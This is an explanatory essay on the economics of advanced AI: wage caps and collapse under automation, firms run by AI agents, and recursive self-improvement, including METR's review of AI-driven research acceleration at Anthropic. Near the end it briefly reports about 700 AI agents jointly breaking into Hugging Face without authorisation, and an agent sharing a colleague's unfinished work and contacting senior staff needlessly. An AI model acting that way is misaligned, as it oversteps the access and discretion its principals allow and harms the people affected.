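This result assumes that people keep at least one necessary task. Jones and Tonetti (2026) write in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the 2019 model allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Their own model adds machines and workers that improve at different rates. They estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They had to ask ChatGPT when each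 task was automated, a step they call "heroic".

Jones and Tonetti project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060, after the last weak links are gone. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects large gains only once machines perform the vast majority of weak-link tasks.

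Critics mostly object to the projected timing of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers possible. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Both sides could accept the formula and still disagree about how long at least one necessary task will require a person.

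A person may also get better at the tasks that remain. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of every task, so one badly done task spoils the whole result. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does the first task at quality 3, the worker can spend all ten hours on the second, and the result is 3 × 10 = 30. The firm gains even though the machine does the first task worse than the worker did.

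At quality 2, the same machine would give only 20, so the firm wouldn't use it. The firm adopts the machine only when its quality passes 2.5, so adoption is abrupt even if quality improves smoothly. The worker is then harder to replace, since a machine has to beat a quality of 10 on the second task, up from 2.5 before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, and that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate job losses.

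Weak links and O-ring effects protect people's wages only while people are still the better or cheaper choice for at least one necessary task. If AI were cheaper and better at every task, people would have no tasks left to concentrate on, and the wage cap would apply.

### How wages fall as the last tasks go

Korinek and Suh model what happens as machines approach those last tasks. They assume that each task needs a certain amount of compute and that machines take over the tasks that need the least first. As automation proceeds, the same stock of machines is spread over more tasks, and the same number of people work on fewer. In the model, people earn more than machines as long as each automated task has more capital at work on it than each remaining task has labour.

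The table shows the results of their formula for an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labour, in which tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. Output and wages are given as multiples of their levels without automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
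| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages peak at about 83% automation, then fall by 85% as automation rises to 91%, while output grows by about another quarter. Wages stop falling before machines can do everything. Beyond 91%, so few tasks require humans that some people have to do the same work as machines, for the same return.

The threshold moves with the amount of capital. With equal amounts of capital and labour it would be at 50%, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate this race for four cases:

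| Automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, and the economy grows about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

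The most important assumption is whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach that maximum and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages can rise forever if there is no maximum, enough hard tasks remain, and investment keeps up.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a tenth of the weight in production, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest of the four cases. Automated research improves the outlook because it raises the productivity of people as well as machines. A government could also keep wages growing by slowing automation, but eventually the economy would give up almost all the output it could have had.

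### Whether workers as a group would be poorer

Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can reproduce any kind of human work, and that compute grows without limit. Wages then settle at or below the value of the compute needed to replace the worker, the same cap as in the worked example.

He also explains why comparative advantage doesn't keep people and AI in separate jobs. Suppose AI did all the contracts and people did all the consultations. As compute grew, contracts would multiply while the number of consultations stayed fixed. If the economy needed both, consultations would become so valuable that firms would use AI for them too, and the cost of AI would then set the price of consultations. People could keep some work that isn't essential to growth, such as hospitality or live performance, but only at wages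 low enough that automating it wouldn't be worthwhile.

Restrepo shows that total wages would nevertheless be higher than in an economy with no AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero, because machine output would grow without limit while the value of human work stayed fixed.

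This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Wages in the table fall by 85% from their peak and end exactly where they were with no automation. Restrepo's guarantee rules out a fall below that level, but not a fall from the much higher wages people earn while machines do most of the work and people are still needed for the rest. The guarantee also applies to workers as a group, so people with a particular skill could lose a lot.

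The guarantee fails if production needs other scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. Producers in the zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI firms could outbid them for both. He replies that the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise. That would help people who own land, but a worker who rents would earn less and probably pay higher rent.

The economics writer Noah Smith and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, also disagree on this point. In a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith argued that compute will always be scarce relative to what people want from it. If an hour of compute is very valuable in its best use, nobody will use it for work a person could do, and that person can earn a good living. In terms of the worked example, he expects r to stay high. He did see a danger if AI competed with people for energy.

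Barnett replied in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage guarantees people something to trade, but not any particular price for it. Firms could add AI workers much faster than anyone could add land or other resources. Each additional worker, human or artificial, would then produce less, and wages could fall below what people need to live.

Barnett has the better argument about what comparative advantage proves. In the example, the person should do consultations whether the cap is $50 or 50 cents. Smith could still be right about wages if demand for compute keeps outrunning supply. But when compute sells for far more than it costs to provide, companies have a strong reason to build more data centres, so a high price is unlikely to last unless chips, energy or permits stay scarce. In *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind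 model of firms, some people also stay employed through comparative advantage around the threshold of ASI, but the model doesn't cover what happens as AI improves beyond that.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives another reason wages could stay high. Production may be possible without people even if machines are not perfect substitutes for them. A restaurant could run without waiters, for example, but a human waiter might add more to an excellent restaurant than to a poor one. More capital would then keep raising the value of human work, even as labour's share of income became tiny.

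### Evidence from the labour market

So far, automation seems to have raised wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor and B.N. Kausik estimate how wages vary with labour's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. They find that labour's share in all twelve is above the level at which wages are highest, so further automation should raise wages. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

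Some occupations may already be past their own turning points. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023), by Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong, studied freelancers on an online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. In their model, better AI helps workers until its performance reaches a turning point, after which further improvement hurts them. Translators got less work and earned less after the release, while web developers got more work. These results fit the model, but freelance work is unusual in how quickly clients can switch to AI, and the platform doesn't record what freelancers earn elsewhere.

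Payroll data cover many more people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of American workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, with little change in pay. Their August 2026 update puts employment in this group 19% below that of their peers, but reports no widespread displacement.

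Critics suspect that the gap has other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. The Stanford team found a similar gap when they left out technology companies and compared workers within the same firm, which answers part of the criticism. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in the first two years.

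Employment figures are also a poor guide to wages. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that if AI lets less skilled people do a job, more of them may work in it for lower pay. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that comparing wages directly can mislead too, because such comparisons usually assume that a job consists of the same tasks before and after AI. If a law firm gives all its routine drafting to AI and keeps only its specialists, the average pay of its lawyers rises, and AI may seem to have helped the lawyers it displaced.

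### Forecasts and early warning

Most forecasters expect far less growth than in the models of full automation. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that all groups expected almost no extra growth if progress is slow, and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it is moderate. Even if progress is rapid and leads to something close to AGI, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

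In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation. Forecasters who expect less than 4% annual growth from rapid AI progress must think that people will remain necessary for much of the work, or that firms will take a long time to adopt AI. Their forecasts therefore provide little evidence about wages in an economy where neither is true.

Past wages can't settle the question either. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages nearly triple between 50% and 80% automation, with no sign of the collapse that begins at 83%. Nobody knows what share of tasks machines do today on the model's scale, or where wages would peak in a real economy.

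The cap on wages could appear in the prices of particular services before it appears in average wages. If human translators' rates begin to follow the price of comparable AI translation, the cap already applies to that job, even if wages in the rest of the economy are still rising.

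## When firms run by AI displace firms of people

Most tests of AI compare one model with one person, but most people work in firms, and an AI can outperform every employee of a firm without outperforming the firm. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that tests of single agents miss much of what determines when AI will transform the economy. They published the essay with *Organizing Intelligence*, a mathematical model of competing firms, and stress that the model's results follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts. Most of the numbers below come from the model's main example, an imaginary economy of fourteen people.

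### Teams and copies

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Every product needs both, so Imas and colleagues score a firm's competence by the harmonic mean of its average skills at the two tasks:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

The poorer skill holds down the overall score, so a coder working alone scores only 1.8. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks scores 3, so it outperforms any individual coder or writer. But a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has an average skill of 5 at each task, and scores 5. A firm of AI copies still scores 3, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses.

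The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) that the team also tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics and economics. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, which is surprising because scores on different mental tests usually correlate. Matching people by complementary strengths would help less if their abilities did correlate.

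The human team's advantage also depends on the model including only one type of AI. A real company could combine specialists as a human firm does, using one system for code and another for prose.

Another advantage of AI is that firms can copy it. Coders' pay rises with demand because nobody can quickly produce more experienced coders. If demand rises for work that an AI does, firms run more copies until the price of the work falls to the cost of the compute. Copying can therefore cut the pay of skilled people even if they all keep their jobs.

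### The best size for a firm

Larger firms can divide work more finely, so the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. One answer is that people in a large firm have to keep track of more colleagues, lose information when they hand over work, and pursue their own careers as well as the firm's goals. Copies of one model might avoid much of this trouble, since they can pass on all their information about a task and work towards a single goal.

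In the example, output per worker is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y-1}$$

where F is the firm's output, m is its number of workers, human or AI, and y is their average ability to coordinate. Competence, L, raises output per worker by the same proportion at every size. The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of coordination, which gets worse as the firm grows if y is below 1.

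Adding a worker raises the logarithm of output per worker by about 1.75/(1+m)² through the division of labour and lowers it by (1 − y)/(1+m) through coordination. These effects balance at the best size:

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

| Average coordination (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × competence |
| 0.96 | 42.75 | 4.8 × competence |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × competence |

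The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so they work best in firms of six. The best size doesn't depend on competence, so an AI that becomes ten times better at every task makes its firm ten times as productive without giving it a reason to grow. Raising coordination from 0.96 to 0.99 quadruples the best size but adds only 14% to output per worker.

Above 1, a firm has no best size, because each new worker adds more to their colleagues' output than the firm loses by having one more worker to coordinate. Output per worker therefore keeps rising as the firm grows. Imas and colleagues call an AI above this threshold "supercooperative", and prove that in a large enough market a single firm running it would supply almost everything. As coordination improved further, that firm could need fewer copies of the AI to satisfy its customers, and would then shrink.

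Crossing the threshold may change little in a small market. With coordination at 1.05, a firm needs about a million copies before each produces twice as much as the most it could produce with coordination at exactly 1. Imas and colleagues also think that regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

### Wages in four regimes

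Imas and colleagues describe four regimes. Minimal AGI is at least as competent as the average person working alone and coordinates at least as well, but it isn't better than the best person at every task. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but doesn't beat everyone at both tasks. ASI beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above 1. That definition sets a much lower bar for ASI than outperforming tens of thousands of organised experts.

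The table gives pay in units of the cost of running one AI copy. People can earn 0.25 outside these firms.

| Regime | AI's task skill | AI's coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
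| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Minimal AGI cuts specialists' pay by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, but nobody loses a job. Supercompetent AI cuts specialists' pay by a further 86% and leaves coordinators earning more than specialists, even though they have a skill of only 1 at each task. To a firm of seven AI copies, a coordinator is worth

$$\frac{1}{12} + (0.97 - 0.78)\ln(8) \approx 0.48$$

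The first term is the coordinator's task skill relative to the AI's. The second is the coordinator's advantage over the AI in coordination, which is worth more in a larger firm. Once the AI coordinates better than people, that advantage disappears and coordinators start to lose their jobs. Comparative advantage keeps specialists employed even alongside ASI.

These wage cuts look less drastic when measured in what the firms sell. Without AI, a unit of output costs 0.30, so a specialist's wage buys about 14 units. With supercompetent AI, the wage is much lower, but it still buys about 14 units because the price falls below 0.03. This is because a team of specialists can produce as much as before, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. The specialists would still be poorer if their rent hadn't fallen too.

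### Gradual and sudden displacement

People in the example keep working for very low pay because their alternatives are worse. To study job losses, Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

In one case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skill rises. People and AI work in the same firm, which replaces people bit by bit. It employs 4.58 specialists when the AI's skill is 3, 2.39 when it is 3.15, and none when it reaches about 3.30. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

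In the other case, the AI's task skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves. The specialists end up in human-only firms, which produce 13.8 units per person. An AI-only firm produces 13.4 units per copy when coordination is 0.84 and 14.1 when it is 0.86. The AI firms overtake the human firms at about 0.852, and the human firms close because a person and a copy cost the same at that point. Specialist employment drops from twelve to zero, although the AI's productivity rises by only about 5% between 0.84 and 0.86.

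Even in the gradual case, a 10% rise in the AI's skill is enough to eliminate every remaining job in the mixed firm. More than seven of the twelve specialists are already out of work before that rise begins, because AI has replaced the human-only firms.

When people and AI have complementary skills and coordinate about equally well, firms that mix them do better than firms made up of only people or only AI, and displacement is gradual. When their skills are similar but one side coordinates much better, mixing them mostly makes the better coordinators less effective. Separate firms then do better, and people can lose their jobs all at once. An economy can switch from the first pattern to the second as AI's coordination improves, so a slow rise in unemployment could come before a sudden one.

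Wages may give some warning. In the sudden case, specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before their firms close. Imas wrote on Substack that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure. But in the mixed firm, pay is already at its minimum of 1, so employment falls to zero without any further change in wages.

### What depends on the formula

Imas and colleagues concede that their formula for output per worker is somewhat ad hoc. The constant 1.75 sets the scale of every firm, and they use values from 0.02 to 3 elsewhere in the paper. At a coordination of 0.75, a constant of 3 would make the best firm size 11, and a constant of 0.5 would make it 1. Their claim that competence doesn't affect firm size also depends on their assumption that competence and coordination are separate. A more competent agent might finish a whole project alone and need fewer colleagues.

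The threshold at 1 depends on how coordination costs grow. In their formula, each doubling of a large firm cuts output per worker by about the same percentage. Suppose instead that each additional worker cuts it by the same percentage, so that the last term in the formula is $e^{-km}$. The best size is then

$$m^* = \sqrt{1.75/k} - 1$$

This formula gives a best size of six when k is about 0.036. If k fell to a hundredth of that, the best size would rise to only 69, compared with 699 in the original formula if 1 − y fell to a hundredth of its value. Under this alternative, firms have a best size unless coordination overhead falls to zero. Nobody knows which formula is closer to how large groups of AI agents behave.

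Sudden displacement can happen well below the threshold at 1, as it does in the example, but it requires the people to be alike. All twelve specialists are equally productive in a balanced team and have the same outside wage, so they all leave at the same point. If some would work for 0.80 and others insisted on 1.20, they would leave one after another as pay fell. A real industry with many kinds of workers would probably shrink over a range of AI ability, though that range could still be narrow.

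### How well AI agents work together now

AI agents still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents worked against each other, lost information in handovers or failed to check results. In another study, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%, and uncoordinated groups multiplied errors by a factor of up to 17.2. These figures come from older models and may already be out of date.

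They also cite a 2026 estimate by Toby Ord that a team's output grows roughly as its size to the power of 0.48 to 0.68. Ten times as many agents would then produce three to five times as much. Under the example's formula, the best firm size would be only two to four copies. But the estimate leaves out how much sooner a large team can finish, which may be the main reason to use one.

Impressive results from large groups of agents may owe little to teamwork. About 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He says agents trained together easily settle into working separately. But agents can coordinate on a large scale. In July 2026, about 700 worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation.

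Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent opinions a group really contains. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.85, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had thirty agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions, the group's answers were no more diverse than a single agent's. On free-form mathematics problems, the effective number of agents was about 1.8 when they saw each other's answers and about 6 when they reconsidered only their own. Most of the improvement credited to debate came from agents reconsidering their answers. Only teams built from different models avoided this limit on the effective number.

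Most of the models in these experiments were small, and they all answered the same exam question instead of dividing up a project. The results are therefore better evidence about shared mistakes than about how an AI-run company would perform. They support the idea that a firm of identical copies lacks an advantage that a varied team has, and that mixing models can provide some of it.

An INSEAD working paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, suggests that the remaining problems are familiar. It finds that the failures catalogued from 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems fit almost perfectly into the standard categories of problems in human organisations. If the problems are the same, AI developers may be able to borrow solutions from management. The fit is only modest evidence for this, because categories broad enough to cover every human organisation will fit many kinds of failure.

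Teams that mix people and AI also have trouble. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick describes a Google study that placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work but also shared a link to a colleague's unfinished poster and contacted senior people about trivial problems. Mollick says executives at many companies tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive, while the company as a whole has not. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with AI being better at doing tasks than at coordinating.

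Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff. This fits their model, in which rising AI competence can make firms smaller when each person manages more AI agents. But cheap software could make start-ups smaller for other reasons, and there is no sign so far of giant firms staffed by AI.

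### How quickly firms would change

In his July keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said he expects reorganisation to take decades. He bases this on a framework he developed with Kapoor, which has four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption and the restructuring of work. He thinks the last stage has barely begun, even among programmers, who adopted AI early.

Narayanan's main precedent is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from one large engine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged factories around the assembly line, with power wherever they needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. This took about 40 years. Narayanan expects attempts to use AI as a "drop-in replacement" for employees to disappoint in the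 same way.

Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion in November 2026 that technologies usually spread quickly once they become useful enough to adopt. Their contribution to productivity then rises rapidly and is soon over. He compares these bursts to many small local "Singularities". As evidence, he cites Fiszbein and colleagues' 2024 work on electrification and Bartel's 2005 work on computer-controlled machines.

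Both men use electrification as an example, and both could be right about it. If each factory takes two years to convert, but factories become ready at different times over 40 years, each conversion is abrupt while the economy changes slowly. AI would be more disruptive if many firms became ready to adopt it at the same time. This might happen because a new model becomes available to thousands of firms on the same day, but differences in their data, customers and legal duties could spread adoption out.

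Competition from new firms could also shorten the process, because an AI-only company, unlike an established one, has no existing staff to retrain or procedures to rewrite. This only partly answers Narayanan, because much of the 40 years went into working out what an electric factory should look like, and nobody yet knows how to organise a large company of AI agents. But the owner of the first successful AI-only company could copy its entire workforce for the price of the compute, whereas a competitor who wanted to imitate the first good electric factory still had to build one and train its workers.

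## Whether AI research done by AI keeps progress gradual

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems, so progress could speed itself up and leave people less time in which they can still compete. People usually call this feedback recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine more intelligent than any person designs even better machines. He thought there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

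### Doubling times that shrink or grow

Suppose an AI's capability doubles in four months, and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

$$4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

The total time stays below 40 months no matter how many doublings occur. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the total grows without limit and progress keeps slowing.

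| Time since the start | Doublings, each 10% faster | Doublings at a constant pace | Doublings, each 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 8.7 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 36 months | 21.9 | 9 | 6.7 |

The three paths are hard to tell apart after one year but differ enormously after three. Under METR's formula, a model's time horizon must double about four times for its success rate on a given task to rise from 20% to 80%. On the accelerating path, the first four doublings take about 14 months, while the 21st through 24th take about seven weeks in total.

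No physical process can go through infinitely many doublings. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. If the curve flattened only after 20 doublings, capability would have grown a millionfold.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues worked out when the feedback would be strong enough. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability, so halving the compute required doubles A. Past improvements usually make new ones harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. But better algorithms also raise AI capability, C, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements.

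They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. If Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, progress accelerates when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

If the total is above 1, the percentage growth rate of A keeps rising even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. The rate is constant at exactly 1, so A grows exponentially, and it falls over time if the total is below 1. If capability in the earlier arithmetic refers to A, a total of about 1.15 means each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a total of about 0.86 means each takes 10% longer.

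For example, suppose the first elasticity is 0.5, and 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable. If 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and that 0.5% rises to 0.7%, the total is 1.06, and progress accelerates. Machines that can do all the research therefore wouldn't necessarily cause Good's explosion, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work.

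Cunningham and colleagues estimate where AI is now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported productivity gains among AI engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4 times at 9% a point, compared with 4 times at 15%. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but has been getting stronger.

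The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the return to research, on which the threshold depends. This return is measured by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The paper cites one estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows 3.5-fold a year and another that it grows tenfold. Switching between them changes the return by a factor of 1.8, while 15% is only 1.7 times 9%.

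### An explosion without more chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, argue that AI progress could accelerate through better software alone, even though chip factories take years to build. They consider AI that can replace every remote worker in AI research. Its owner could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and better software would let the same chips run even more.

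In Eth and Davidson's model, progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition programs at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18.

But compute for experiments was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Suppose efficiency triples each year while staff numbers double and compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold. If the gains are credited to staff alone, each doubling of staff brings about 1.6 doublings of efficiency. If staff and experiments matter equally, doubling both brings only about 1.2. With a fixed stock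 of chips, AI would multiply the researchers but not the compute for experiments. Doubling the researchers would then bring about 0.6 doublings of efficiency, and the acceleration would fade.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If the cost of an experiment fell as fast as the cost of an AI researcher, the figure in this example would return to 1.2. They also argue that training runs, which take months, could become shorter as algorithms improve. But if a company uses those improvements to train a more capable model, the run takes as long as before.

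Nobody has measured how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive. In practice, the stock of chips would probably keep growing, because better AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on compute. That would make an explosion more likely than the fixed-chip argument suggests, though the feedback through revenue is slower.

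### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a piece of code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", which end unless AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

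They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback requires only narrow capabilities, so a model could become superhuman at optimising code, use that skill to produce better optimisers, and still be a poor manager. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they would have to keep benefiting enough from the better algorithms, and a lack of suitable training data might prevent that.

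Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration might cover everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Hanson similarly thinks explosive progress in those fields could leave most jobs unaffected for decades. A system that improved only in this way would be far ahead of people at some tasks but not others, so it would not be vastly superhuman.

### What METR found at Anthropic

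Most evidence about this feedback is inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside look so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with its staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

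METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

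The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

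Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

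Anthropic's automation index has risen even faster. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervised Claude's work. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for this extrapolation, especially since the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

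### Faster work and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regards these polls as very weak evidence.

Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the whole job would go only 2.2 times as fast, so further acceleration would depend mostly on the other 45%.

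People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. When METR (2026) timed open-source programmers using tools from late 2025, people from an earlier study finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. The true gain may be much larger, because the experiment probably missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most.

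A doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds staff and compute fixed, but AI companies have been adding both. A new method can also raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI's own research probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

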